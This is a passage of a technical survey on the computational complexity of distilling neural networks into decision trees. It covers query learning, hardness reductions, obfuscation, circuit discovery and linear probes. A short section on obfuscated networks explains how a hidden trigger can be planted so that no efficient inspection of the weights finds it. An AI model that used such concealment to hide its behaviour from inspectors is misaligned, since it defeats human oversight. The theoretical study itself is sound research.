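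Restricting the queries to a fixed pool of realistic inputs avoids the mixtures but can require many more queries. Suppose the pool is the 1,000 inputs with exactly one bit equal to 1, and the source model outputs the value of one unknown bit. Each query then tests a single candidate, so the search can take 999 queries instead of 10. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) studies pools of n points with d coordinates, labelled by a tree with k leaves and k possible labels. Its algorithm finds all n labels with 2^O(k) · (d + log n) queries. This bound is linear in d, while the junta bound is logarithmic in d.

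### Juntas from random examples

A brute-force learner that has only labelled examples tries every set of five bits and checks whether the labels depend on those bits alone. For d = 1,000 there are 8.25 trillion such sets. The difficulty is in this search, since the learner needs few examples. Under coin-flip inputs, two different 5-juntas disagree on at least 1/32 of all inputs, and a count like the one for depth-3 trees shows that about 1,800 examples determine the junta with probability 99%.

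The difficulty depends on the type of algorithm and on whether the labels are noisy. The lower bound of order d^k applies only to statistical-query algorithms, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for algorithms in general. Without noise, the fastest known methods take d^(ck) time for some constant c below 1, and a method whose exponent grows more slowly than k would be a breakthrough.

The standard conjecture for noisy labels is that finding k bits from noisy examples of their parity takes d^Ω(k) time, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k. The conjecture applies to juntas too, because parities are juntas. Boix-Adserà cites a version with d^k steps, which is too strong because an algorithm by Gregory Valiant, listed in the survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), learns k-juntas from noisy examples in roughly d^(0.8k) time. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, d^k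 is 10^15 and d^(0.8k) is 10^12, which is still far more than 305 queries.

In distillation the source model labels the examples without noise, so the noise-free case is the relevant one for comparing queries to a network with learning from its labels. The evidence that learning from random examples is hard is weaker in this case, and consists of the statistical-query theorem and decades without a fast algorithm. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that the best known methods take d^Θ(k) time with random examples and time polynomial in d and 2^k with queries.

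### Decision trees from random examples

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published the standard algorithm for learning decision trees in 1989. It uses the rank of a tree, a measure of how bushy the tree is. A leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a node have different ranks, the node's rank is the larger of the two. If they have the same rank, the node's rank is one higher. In the running example, the nodes that test bits 42 and 90 have rank 1. So do the nodes that test bits 17 and 58, because each has a leaf on one side and a subtree of rank 1 on the other. The root has two subtrees of rank 1, so the tree has rank 2. A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log2(s).

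To find a tree of rank r that fits a set of labelled examples, the algorithm tries each bit as the root. It splits the examples by the value of that bit and searches each part for a tree of rank r − 1.

- If both searches succeed, it joins the two trees and stops.
- If both fail, it tries the next bit.
- If only one succeeds, it searches the other part for a tree of rank r and tries no further bits, whatever the result.

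The last rule limits the running time. A tree of rank r that fits all the examples also fits each part of them, so if no such tree fits one part, none fits the whole set and trying other roots cannot help. If a suitable tree exists, the search succeeds when it tries that tree's root, because at most one of the two subtrees below the root can have rank r.

Let T(d, r) be the time for rank r on d bits. The algorithm makes at most 2d searches of rank r − 1 and one of rank r with a bit fewer, so, apart from the time spent splitting the examples,

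T(d, r) ≤ 2d · T(d − 1, r − 1) + T(d − 1, r).

Applying this repeatedly gives an upper bound of about (2d²)^r. Since r is at most log2(s), the time is d^O(log s), which grows faster than any polynomial in d and s. A tree with 1,000 leaves has rank at most 9, so for d = 100 the bound is about 5 × 10^38.

The algorithm works for every distribution as long as the labels contain no errors, but the tree it returns is only guaranteed to have low rank. A tree of rank 9 on 100 bits can have about 2 trillion leaves, even if a tree with 1,000 leaves would also fit. The best known method for finding the smallest tree is dynamic programming over all partial settings of the bits. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) describes this method, which needs only on the order of s log d examples but takes 2^O(d) time.

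The statistical-query bound for trees matches the running time of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm. A tree with s leaves can compute the parity of log2(s) bits by testing them all on every path, so the argument for parities gives a bound of d^Ω(log s). Algorithms that don't rely on statistical queries might be faster. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems*, connect that possibility to the nearest codeword problem for error-correcting codes, which is to decide whether a received string is within k changed bits of some string in a given linear code. The best known approximation algorithms are off by a factor of about n/log n, where n measures the size of the code. An algorithm that learned trees in d^o(log s) time, a smaller exponent than Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's, would reduce that factor to about log n.

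The same reduction rules out polynomial-time learning of trees from random examples if W[1] ≠ FPT, a standard assumption about problems with a small parameter such as k. It also rules out finding a tree with accuracy 1/2 + 1/poly(d), which is slightly better than a coin flip. The proof covers learners that receive only random examples, so a learner with queries might still do better.

### An accurate predictor that is not a tree

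Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed in 1993 how much queries can help when the inputs are coin flips. Write output 0 as +1 and output 1 as −1. For a set S of bits, let χ_S(x) be +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 otherwise. Every function f of d bits is a weighted sum of these parities,

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all sets S. The weight f̂(S), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

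The tree in the running example has only 13 non-zero coefficients out of 2^100. The coefficient of bit 3 is 1/2. The other twelve are each 1/4 or −1/4, and they belong to the sets {17}, {42}, {17, 42}, {58}, {90} and {58, 90}, and to the same six sets with bit 3 added. These 13 coefficients are enough to compute the tree's output on any input.

Larger trees also concentrate their weight on relatively few sets. Each leaf adds at most 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so this sum is at most s for a tree with s leaves. If an algorithm drops every coefficient smaller than ε/s, at most s²/ε coefficients remain, and the squares of the dropped ones add up to at most (ε/s) × s = ε. A wrong sign requires the remaining sum to be off by at least 1, so its sign is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

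The algorithm still has to locate them among 2^d sets. It sorts the sets by which of the first j bits they contain, and estimates the total squared weight of all the sets that contain exactly the bits A among those j. This total equals the average of

f(x, z) f(x′, z) χ_A(x) χ_A(x′),

where x and x′ are two independent random settings of the first j bits and z is a random setting of the rest. Both inputs contain the same z, and random examples practically never supply such a pair. With queries the algorithm can construct as many as it needs.

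The algorithm starts with all sets in one group. At each stage, it splits every group into the sets that contain the next bit and the sets that don't, then discards any group whose total weight is below (ε/s)². Since all the weights add up to 1, at most (s/ε)² groups remain after each stage, and after d stages each remaining group is a single set. In the running example, at most 13 groups have nonzero weight at any stage, so the algorithm needs at most 26 estimates per bit and 2,600 in total. For trees in general, the running time is polynomial in d, s and 1/ε.

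The resulting predictor is accurate, but it is a weighted vote of up to s²/ε parities, or 100 million for s = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. It doesn't help someone who wants a flowchart. When inputs are uniformly random bits and the learner can make queries, learning to predict a tree's output takes polynomial time, but producing a small tree remains computationally demanding.

### Small trees for coin-flip inputs

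Practical tree-growing programs choose one test at a time. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) analyses a version of this method that measures each bit's influence, which is the probability that the output changes when a fresh coin flip replaces that bit. In the running example, bit 3 has influence 0.3125, the other four relevant bits have influence 0.125 each, and the other 95 have none. The algorithm puts the most influential bit at the root, fixes it to 0 on one branch and 1 on the other, and repeats the procedure on each branch.

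On this example the greedy algorithm finds the right root. In general, if some tree with s leaves computes f, the greedy tree reaches high accuracy by size s^O(log s). For some such f, it has no useful accuracy until its size is close to s^(log s), so always splitting on the most influential bit can produce a much larger tree than necessary.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, keep the influence measure but consider several candidates for each test. They rely on a fact about pruning a tree for f. Given a threshold τ, pruning replaces each node that tests a bit whose influence at that node is at most τ with whichever of the node's two subtrees agrees better with f. The added error is at most τ times the tree's average depth, which is at most log2(s). Setting τ = ε/log2(s) therefore keeps the added error to at most ε, and every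 node in the pruned tree tests a bit with influence above τ.

At most log2(s)/τ = (log2 s)²/ε bits can reach the threshold, because the influences of all bits on a tree with s leaves add up to at most log2(s). The algorithm considers only these bits as roots. For each one, it tries every way of dividing the allowed number of leaves between the two sides, solves the two smaller problems, and keeps the best tree. It stores each solution to avoid solving the same problem twice. It also limits the depth to log2(s/ε), because at most a fraction ε of coin-flip inputs go deeper in a tree with s leaves.

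The running time is about

d² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

and the output has at most s leaves. If s is polynomial in d and ε is constant, this is d^O(log log d), which is close to polynomial. The previous record was d^O(log d), and it had stood even for algorithms that held an explicit description of f. However, the numbers are still large for trees of ordinary size. For s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 the bound allows 993 candidates per node and a depth of 13, which makes about 10^39 sequences of tests. The advantage lies in the dependence on d: beyond 993 bits, further bits don't add candidates, and the time grows only with d².

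The algorithm also has an agnostic version. If the best tree with s leaves has error opt, it returns a tree of that size with error at most opt + ε. This matters for trained networks, which rarely equal a small tree exactly. A function that is only close to a tree can have many bits with influence above τ, so Blanc and colleagues run the search on a smoothed version of f. Its value at x is the average of f over inputs made by redrawing a few randomly chosen bits of x. For monotone functions, whose output never goes from 1 to 0 when an input bit goes from 0 to 1, the algorithm can use random examples instead of queries.

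*Open Problem* (2022) asks whether polynomial time is possible. The 2021 bound remains in use, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) builds on it to address a practical weakness. The guarantee holds only for coin-flip inputs, and a user may not know whether the inputs are coin flips. A testable learner checks this. It may reject the data, but it must accept coin flips, and any model it returns must be nearly the best in its class. For trees of size s, a testable learner with queries takes (d/ε)^O(log(s/ε)) time, so adding the check brings back an exponent like the one in Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm.

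Much of that running time may be unavoidable. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that, if learning noisy parities of k bits takes d^Ω(k) time, so does testable learning of k-juntas with queries. This holds even if the learner's error may exceed the best possible error by a constant factor. The difficulty arises when the source model may be far from every junta. The fast junta algorithm avoids it by assuming that the source model is exactly a junta, and under that assumption it succeeds for every distribution.

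*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) extends the analysis of the greedy method from uniformly random bits to product distributions, in which the bits are still independent but each can have its own probability of being 1. Arbitrary correlations between bits are much harder to handle.

### Hardness for general distributions

PAC-distillation requires an algorithm to work for every distribution D. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, prove that finding a small tree under this requirement is hard even with queries. Their learner receives random examples from D and may query f, which some tree of size s computes exactly. It must output a tree of size s with error at most ε. For some fixed ε above 0, a polynomial-time learner of this kind would give a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

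Earlier hardness proofs for random examples do not carry over to queries. They start from a problem such as set cover, the task of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of some collection. The function to be learned outputs 1 if at least one bit corresponding to a set in a smallest cover is 1. A learner with queries can set one bit at a time to 1 and read off the cover from the outputs. Answering those queries in the reduction would also require already knowing the cover.

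Koch and colleagues therefore choose a function that is easy to compute but whose smallest decision tree is hard to find. They start from a graph with n vertices and m edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard, even approximately. The function has one input bit per vertex. It outputs 1 if exactly two bits are 1 and their vertices are joined by an edge, and 0 otherwise, so it is easy to compute from a list of the edges.

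In any decision tree for this function, the all-zero input follows a path to a leaf labeled 0. If that path tested neither endpoint of some edge, the input with 1s only at those two endpoints would reach the same leaf, but its output should be 1. The vertices tested on the path therefore form a vertex cover.

The rest of the tree needs at least one node per edge. When an input with 1s at the two ends of an edge leaves the path, the tree has tested only one of the ends. It still has to test the other, because the output would be 0 if that bit were 0. If every vertex cover has at least k′ vertices, the tree therefore has at least k′ + m tests. Conversely, a cover with k vertices gives a tree with at most k + m + mn tests, where the last term counts the tests that check that all the other bits are 0.

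That last term is too large for the comparison to work. Take a graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges, and suppose the question is whether it has a cover of 600 vertices or whether every cover has at least 660. A cover of 600 guarantees a tree with at most 1,502,100 tests, while the lower bound in the other case is only 2,160. The authors solve this by adding ℓ further blocks of n bits to the input. In the modified function the two bounds become

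(ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn and (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m).

At ℓ = 25,000 they are 54,002,100 and 54,002,160, so a tree with at most 54,002,100 tests exists if the graph has a cover of 600, and does not exist if every cover has at least 660. An algorithm that always found the smallest tree would therefore distinguish these two cases.

A learner's tree may make errors, so the proof also has to exclude small trees that are only approximately right. For the original function, the argument above uses only the all-zero input, the n inputs with a single 1 and the m inputs that represent edges, which total 2,501 in the example. If D gives these inputs equal probability, a tree with error below 1/2,501 is right on all of them, so the same lower bound applies. Koch and colleagues call this step "hardness distillation", a name unrelated to model distillation. To allow a constant error, they use graphs in which each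 vertex has a bounded number of edges. A tree with a small error still yields a set of vertices that covers most edges, and finding a small set of this kind is also hard.

The paper describes its lower bound as exponential, assuming that SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, takes exponential time. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a tree problem with roughly n² bits, so the bound is closer to 2^√d, where d is the number of bits. The dynamic-programming method takes 2^O(d) time, and the paper leaves open whether a tighter reduction can close this gap.

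The lower bound depends on requiring the output to be a tree. In the same year as Kushilevitz and Mansour, Nader Bshouty gave a polynomial-time query algorithm for functions computed by small trees that outputs a logical formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs. The lower bound also concerns the worst case over functions and distributions, and a particular network may have structure an algorithm can use. Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees relies on such structure in the network's internal activations. But the functions in the reduction are hard to distill even for an algorithm given their complete description.

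### Trees of nearly the smallest size

A tree twice as large as necessary would often be readable enough. The 2023 proof does not rule out a fast algorithm for finding one, because the gap between its two bounds is a small fraction of the tree's size. A more careful version of the same reduction could not rule it out either, because a simple greedy method finds vertex covers within a factor of 2 of the smallest.

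In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch and colleagues widen the gap by combining r copies of the function, each with its own input, into a new function that outputs 1 if an odd number of the copies output 1. If a tree with s leaves computes one copy, a tree with s^r leaves computes the combination by running the tree for the first copy, continuing from each leaf with the tree for the second, and so on. They prove that, up to small corrections, no smaller tree is possible when s is the fewest leaves that can compute one copy. If one copy needs (1 + δ)s leaves, the combination therefore needs about (1 + δ)^r · s^r, so with 70 copies a gap of 1% grows to a factor of about 2.

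The proof requires a very precise lower bound for combined functions. Earlier results showed only that the combination needs a tree of size (s′)^(cr), where s′ is the size needed for one copy and c is a constant below 1. Even c = 0.99 would be too weak here, because if s′ = 1.01s, then (s′)^0.99 is smaller than s for every s above 2, and the gap would vanish.

It follows that for any constant C, finding a tree at most C times larger than necessary is NP-hard with queries, at an error level that depends on C. If SAT has no randomised quasi-polynomial-time algorithm (one that runs in time 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c), the problem is hard even for factors that grow with s, up to 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ below 1. The table shows what is known about polynomial-time algorithms when D is arbitrary.

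| Tree the learner must return | Random examples only | Random examples and queries |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than the smallest exact tree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most C times larger, for a constant C | ruled out under standard assumptions | NP-hard |
| Any size | ruled out if W[1] ≠ FPT | open |

The open case matters less for readability because it allows trees too large to read. The fastest known algorithm for it is still Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's from 1989, which does not use queries. Koch and colleagues conjecture that queries cannot help, meaning that no algorithm with query access runs in d^o(log s) time and returns an accurate tree, however large, for every distribution.

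## Limits that remain when the weights are known

The benefit of knowing a model's weights, beyond being able to query it, depends on the source class. Knowing them makes an infeasible problem trivial for some classes but leaves the worst case as hard as before for others.

### Programs that reveal more than their outputs

Pseudorandom functions, a standard tool of cryptography, can be distilled efficiently from their weights but not from queries alone. Each function f_k in such a family has a secret key k of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute f_k quickly, but without it, no efficient algorithm that queries f_k can distinguish it from a function whose output on every input is an independent coin flip.

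A query learner therefore cannot predict f_k on fresh random inputs noticeably better than chance. If it could, running it on an unknown function and finding accuracy well above one half would show that the function was pseudorandom, since no learner can predict a truly random function's values on new inputs. The obstacle is computing time. A count like the one for depth-3 trees shows that about 9,300 labelled examples are enough to rule out every key with error above 1%, but trying the keys one by one could take 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. Distilling the family into itself takes no samples and almost no time.

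That example is easy because the source model already has the form that the target class requires. Its owner might first rewrite the program so that the key no longer appears in it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that for some functions no rewriting can hide the secret. Their idea uses two programs that share two secret strings, α and β:

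- P outputs β on the input α, and 0 on every other input.
- Q takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

If α and β have 100 bits each, someone with only query access almost always gets only 0s, and cannot distinguish P from a program that always outputs 0. Someone with the code can feed P into Q and get a 1. This works however P's code is written, because Q only runs it. The full proof merges P and Q into one program.

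A distiller could replace P with the constant 0 and still be accurate on most distributions, so this pair of programs doesn't separate the two kinds of access for PAC-distillation. Barak and colleagues also construct pseudorandom function families with the same weakness, and for these a constant is wrong about half the time.

### Shrinking a tree that is already written down

Knowing the weights can add little when learning decision trees. Koch and colleagues note that their 2023 hardness proof for query learners also covers an algorithm that receives full descriptions of the function and the distribution, even if the function is given as a decision tree.

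Writing down some tree for the function is easy, because all the vertices of the graph together form a vertex cover. In the earlier example with 1,000 vertices, this tree has at most 64,002,500 tests, and it is hard to decide whether an equivalent tree with at most 54,002,100 exists. The second tree would be only about 16% smaller, but an algorithm that could always find such a tree when one exists would solve an NP-hard problem.

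The same hardness for neural networks follows by a short inference, because a tree is easy to rewrite as a network with one neuron for each leaf that outputs 1. If x3 stands for bit 3 and so on, the tree in the running example becomes

max(0, x17 + x42 − x3 − 1) + max(0, x3 + x58 − 1) + max(0, x3 + x90 − x58 − 1).

An algorithm that quickly distils networks into the smallest possible trees could also minimise any tree, by first converting it into a network. Every path of the original tree can be read from that network's weights. Finding a better arrangement of tests is still difficult, and more readable weights would not remove that difficulty.

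Zantema and Bodlaender (1999), in *Finding small equivalent decision trees is hard*, proved that finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, and asked whether a fast algorithm could find one close to the smallest. Sieling (2002), in *Minimization of Decision Trees is Hard to Approximate*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an equivalent tree within a constant factor of the smallest, unless P = NP.

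Researchers had already proved a similar result for fitting trees to labelled examples, but the proof used functions that are a single clause. Sieling points out that this proof fails when the algorithm is given a tree for the function, because minimising a tree for one clause is trivial. Knowing the function removes some of the hardness of learning, so Sieling had to find functions whose smallest trees are hard to find even when the function is known.

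Sieling's proof first turns a logical formula with n variables into a covering problem. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimal value is 46n/3. If every assignment leaves at least a fraction γ of the clauses unsatisfied, the optimal value is at least (46 + γ)n/3. Each clause has three literals, so γ is at most 1/8 and the gap is below 0.3%. A second step carries a small gap over to tree sizes. Sieling then shows how to convert any algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee into one whose factor is as close to 1 as desired, which the small gap rules out.

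Sieling's theorem applies when the new tree must agree with the old one on every input, but PAC-distillation allows some errors. Koch and colleagues showed in 2024 that, when the permitted error ε is small enough, finding a tree within a constant factor of the smallest size is still NP-hard. This holds even if the algorithm is given the original tree, a list of inputs and the exact probability of each input. Samples would not help, because the algorithm already knows the distribution.

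The proof has little bearing on trees of ordinary size, because combining 70 copies of the function, as in the earlier example, would turn the tree with 64 million tests into one with about 10^546.

### When the source is a logical circuit

The difficulty also depends on how the source model is given. Loff and Milovanov (2024), in *The hardness of decision tree complexity*, study the smallest depth of a tree that computes a given function of n bits. If the function is given as a complete table of outputs, dynamic programming finds this depth in about n · 3^n steps. This is polynomial in the table's length, 2^n, but for 100 bits it is about 5 × 10^49 steps.

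If the function is given as a logical circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is then as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and those problems include all of NP and probably more. Loff and Milovanov explain the connection with a game. In each round, Alice names an input bit and Bob chooses its value. Alice wins if, after r rounds, the output no longer depends on the remaining bits. A tree of depth r exists exactly when Alice can always win, because she can use the tree to choose which bit to name next. In the running example, she names bit 3 first and wins in three rounds.

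One or two neurons can compute each gate of a circuit, so finding the smallest depth of an equivalent decision tree is at least as hard for a neural network as for a circuit. But Loff and Milovanov's theorem concerns trees that are correct on every input. PAC-distillation allows errors on rare inputs, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that PAC-distillation is PSPACE-hard.

### Deliberately scrambled networks

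Cryptographers can also make a program hard to read on purpose. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Barak and colleagues proposed this definition in 2001 as a weaker alternative to a kind of obfuscation they had proved impossible. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build one from well-studied cryptographic assumptions, but known constructions are far too slow to be practical.

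Suppose two networks of the same size compute the same tree, but the tree is easy to read from the weights of only one. Once one of them is obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell which one it was. A distiller that works on the obfuscated version of the readable network must therefore work about equally often on the obfuscated version of the other, since otherwise its success rate could be used to tell them apart. Anyone could then distil the unreadable network by obfuscating it first. So if some network of that size that computes the same tree is hard to distil, obfuscating the readable one makes it hard to distil too.

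Obfuscation cannot hide anything that can be learned from queries. The junta algorithm still finds the five relevant bits in the running example with a few hundred queries, even if the network has been scrambled. But obfuscation can hide how a program behaves on rare inputs. The standard argument uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches 100 random bits into 200 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from 200 random bits. For a 200-bit string y, let T_y be the program that outputs 1 on any input that the generator maps to y, and 0 on all other inputs.

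- If y is random, it is almost certainly not an output of the generator, which has at most 2^100 of them. T_y then always outputs 0, and its scrambled version looks like the scrambled version of an equally long program that simply returns 0.
- If y is the generator's output on a secret input α, it still looks random. The scrambled T_y therefore looks the same as before, even though it outputs 1 on α.

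Therefore, no efficient method of inspecting weights can find every hidden trigger. PAC-distillation doesn't require finding them, because if α is rare, the constant 0 is an accurate copy, and if α is common, the samples will include it. These arguments apply to deliberately scrambled networks and are not evidence that ordinary training has a similar effect.

### Free data and infeasible computation

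By the zero-sample theorem, distillation needs no data whenever the target class contains an exact copy of the source model, but finding that copy can be computationally infeasible. As an artificial example, suppose the source model outputs the same 617-digit number N on every input, and N is the product of two large primes. Each model in the target class stores two primes and outputs their product. Only the model that stores the prime factors of N ever agrees with the source model. An algorithm with unlimited time could find this model without samples, but doing so requires factoring N, which no publicly known method can do for numbers of this size on existing computers.

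Boix-Adserà nevertheless lists as an open question whether there are "natural" cases in which distillation is statistically possible but computationally hard. The paper does not define "natural", but the term presumably excludes the factoring example, since nobody would choose its target class in practice.

Tree minimisation is a more natural example, since people want small trees, and the target class in the hardness proof contains an exact copy of the original function whenever a small enough tree exists. But the functions in that proof encode specially chosen graphs, and the distribution is concentrated on inputs chosen so that errors are heavily penalised. Nobody has yet proved a comparable gap for the networks that training typically produces, on the inputs people use them for.

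### Finding circuits inside a network

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network that reproduce some behaviour on their own. Finding one amounts to distillation with parts of the source network as the target class. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many versions of this problem for multilayer perceptrons. They find that many are intractable, including some in which the circuit is small or an approximate answer is enough, but that some more modest versions have efficient algorithms.

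A simple network built from a graph shows where such hardness can come from. Each of its neurons is either on or off:

- One neuron for each vertex is on if its own input bit is 1.
- One neuron for each edge is on if at least one of its two vertex neurons is on.
- The output neuron is on if all the edge neurons are on.

When every input bit is 1, the output is 1. The task is to switch off as many neurons as possible without changing this output. Every edge neuron must stay on, and the remaining vertex neurons must form a vertex cover. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges, a circuit of 2,101 neurons (1,500 edge neurons, 600 vertex neurons and the output neuron) exists exactly when the graph has a cover of 600 vertices. Since finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, finding the smallest circuit is also NP-hard, even for a single known input and with all the weights known.

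A circuit that cannot lose any single neuron is much easier to find. One can switch off the neurons one by one and restore each one whose loss changes the output. This takes 2,501 runs of the example network, but the result can be far larger than the smallest circuit. Suppose the graph is a star, with one central vertex joined to 999 others. If the procedure switches off the central neuron first, it has to keep the other 999 vertex neurons, although the central one alone would have been enough.

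Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that understanding circuits remains hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that approximation does not avoid the problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. This is compatible with the hardness results, which rule out only algorithms that are fast on every network. An algorithm may still be fast on many networks, or guarantee that a circuit is correct without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

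### Why an assumption about the source model is necessary

Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can distil every network that computes a small tree into a tree of nearly the smallest size for every input distribution. An efficient algorithm with this guarantee must therefore assume that the source model has additional structure. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* describes using such structure as the main advantage of PAC-distillation over PAC learning.

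The linear representation assumption plays this role in Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees. For general distributions, the algorithm's running time grows with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the functions in those results need very deep trees. If the smallest vertex cover in the example graph has 600 vertices, some path in the tree must test at least 600 bits, so 2^r is at least 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180. For shallow trees, 2^r is small enough that the algorithm is efficient if the assumption holds.

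## Whether trained networks meet the linear representation assumption

Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees has two phases. It first searches for clauses that weighted sums of the source network's activations can reproduce. A clause is a set of tests on single input bits, and an input satisfies it by passing all of them. The search starts from the empty clause, which every input satisfies, and extends clauses by one test at a time. It checks each clause with a linear probe, which means fitting a weighted sum of the activations to the clause and measuring the error. In the second phase, the algorithm uses the clauses it has found to build the tree that best matches the network's outputs. The theorem behind it assumes that for every path clause S of the hidden tree (the tests along a path that starts at the root) there is a coefficient vector w_S whose norm (its length as a vector) is at most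 a fixed number τ, such that

w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x,

where AND_S(x) is 1 if x passes all the tests in S and 0 otherwise. The tree in the running example has 11 path clauses, one for each node, and the equation must hold for each of them on all 2^100 inputs.

The theorem assumes exact equality on every input, which is unrealistic because training usually brings a network only close to its target. But a weaker condition is enough for the algorithm. It probes a clause only to decide whether to extend it by another bit, so in the running example only the five clauses at nodes that contain a test have to pass. A clause with i tests passes if some weighted sum with norm at most τ reproduces it with a mean squared error of at most 2^(−i−3) over coin-flip inputs. A clause with one test has variance 1/4 and a permitted error of 1/16, so the weighted sum has to account for 75% of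 the variance. The required share is 83% for two tests and approaches 87.5% for long clauses.

This approximate version still excludes a network that only stores its input bits. The best weighted sum of bits 3 and 17 reproduces the clause "bit 3 is 0 and bit 17 is 1" with an error of 1/16. That is twice the permitted 1/32, which is enough for the probe to reject the clause with high probability. If the probe wrongly rejects a path clause, the search may never reach the longer clauses that extend it.

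### Tests on trained networks

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random trees on 100 bits, with five trees for each depth from 2 to 5. At each clause length, the implementation fits a probe to every candidate clause on 1,000 inputs and keeps the k clauses with the lowest error on 10,000 others, instead of using a norm threshold. With k = 50, it recovered all five trees of depth 3 after probing 1.4% of the 1.3 million possible clauses. At depth 5 with k = 10, the extracted trees agreed with the originals on 69% to 81% of inputs. With k = 1,000, agreement rounded to 100% for four trees and 97% for the fifth, and the algorithm probed about 0.02% of the 2.5 billion possible clauses.

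The path clauses in these networks were therefore much easier to read than most other clauses, although the deeper trees needed a wider search. This is good evidence for a ranked version of the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for any particular τ. The networks also learned small trees from uniformly random bits, which is far from how people train networks in practice.

For language models, the evidence comes mostly from linear probes, which researchers have used to recover the truth of a statement, the longitude and latitude of a place, and the positions on an Othello board. *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, a 2026 theory paper, notes that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of features, do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

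A successful probe may be detecting something simpler than the concept it is named for. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probes for toxicity, sentiment and truth back to features inside the model. Two first-layer features carry most of the toxicity signal it finds, and one first-layer feature responds to strong expletives and slurs. For truth, the most informative features detect falsehoods. On ordinary text, a probe can rely on vocabulary instead of the concept because the two tend to occur together. The experiments with trees avoid this problem because their input bits are independent coin flips, but a distiller that used natural inputs would face it.

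The assumption also requires one coefficient vector to work for all inputs. The finding stated in the title of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that a vector fitted to short prompts may fail later in a long conversation.

### How training could produce the features

Research on how networks learn functions of a few bits gives one reason to expect linear features. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, study two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using one small batch of examples at a time. They write bits as +1 and −1 and compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

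h1 = z1z2z3 and h2 = z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3.

Any method that fits a weighted sum of features fixed in advance needs at least order d³ examples to learn either function. SGD can learn h2, but not h1, from a number of examples proportional to d.

The difference comes from the first steps of training. When all the first-layer weights are zero, the gradient for the weight of bit j is proportional to the average of the target times z_j. For h2 this average is 1 for z1 and 0 for every other bit, so the neurons begin to respond to z1. The slope of a neuron's activation then depends on z1, so the gradient for the second bit's weight also depends on the average of h2 · z1z2, which is 1. The neurons then learn to respond to the third bit in the same way. For h1 all the initial averages are zero, so there is no initial gradient to move the first-layer weights.

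A function has the merged-staircase property if the sets of bits corresponding to its non-zero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each set adds at most one new bit. Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from order d examples in their setting, and sufficient except for a negligible set of degenerate functions. The running example has the property because each of its five relevant bits has a non-zero coefficient of its own. But some of the degenerate functions are symmetric, and swapping bits 17 and 42 leaves the example unchanged, so the theorem doesn't establish whether SGD learns this tree from order d examples.

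Other functions require a jump of several new bits at once. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap as the size of the largest unavoidable jump, and conjecture that learning takes about d^max(leap, 2) time. They prove a version for two-layer networks and Gaussian inputs, under further technical conditions, and show that training learns the relevant bits in sequence. A tree that computes the parity of three bits has leap 3, so the conjecture predicts a learning time on the order of a million at d = 100.

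If enough neurons respond only to the relevant bits, and their weights and biases are sufficiently varied, weighted sums of their activations can in general reproduce any function of those bits. For five bits, these functions include all 3^5 = 243 clauses, since each bit can be required to be 1, required to be 0 or left out, and the 11 path clauses are among them. This supports the linear representation assumption for shallow networks that have learned juntas, but the theorems do not bound the size of τ.

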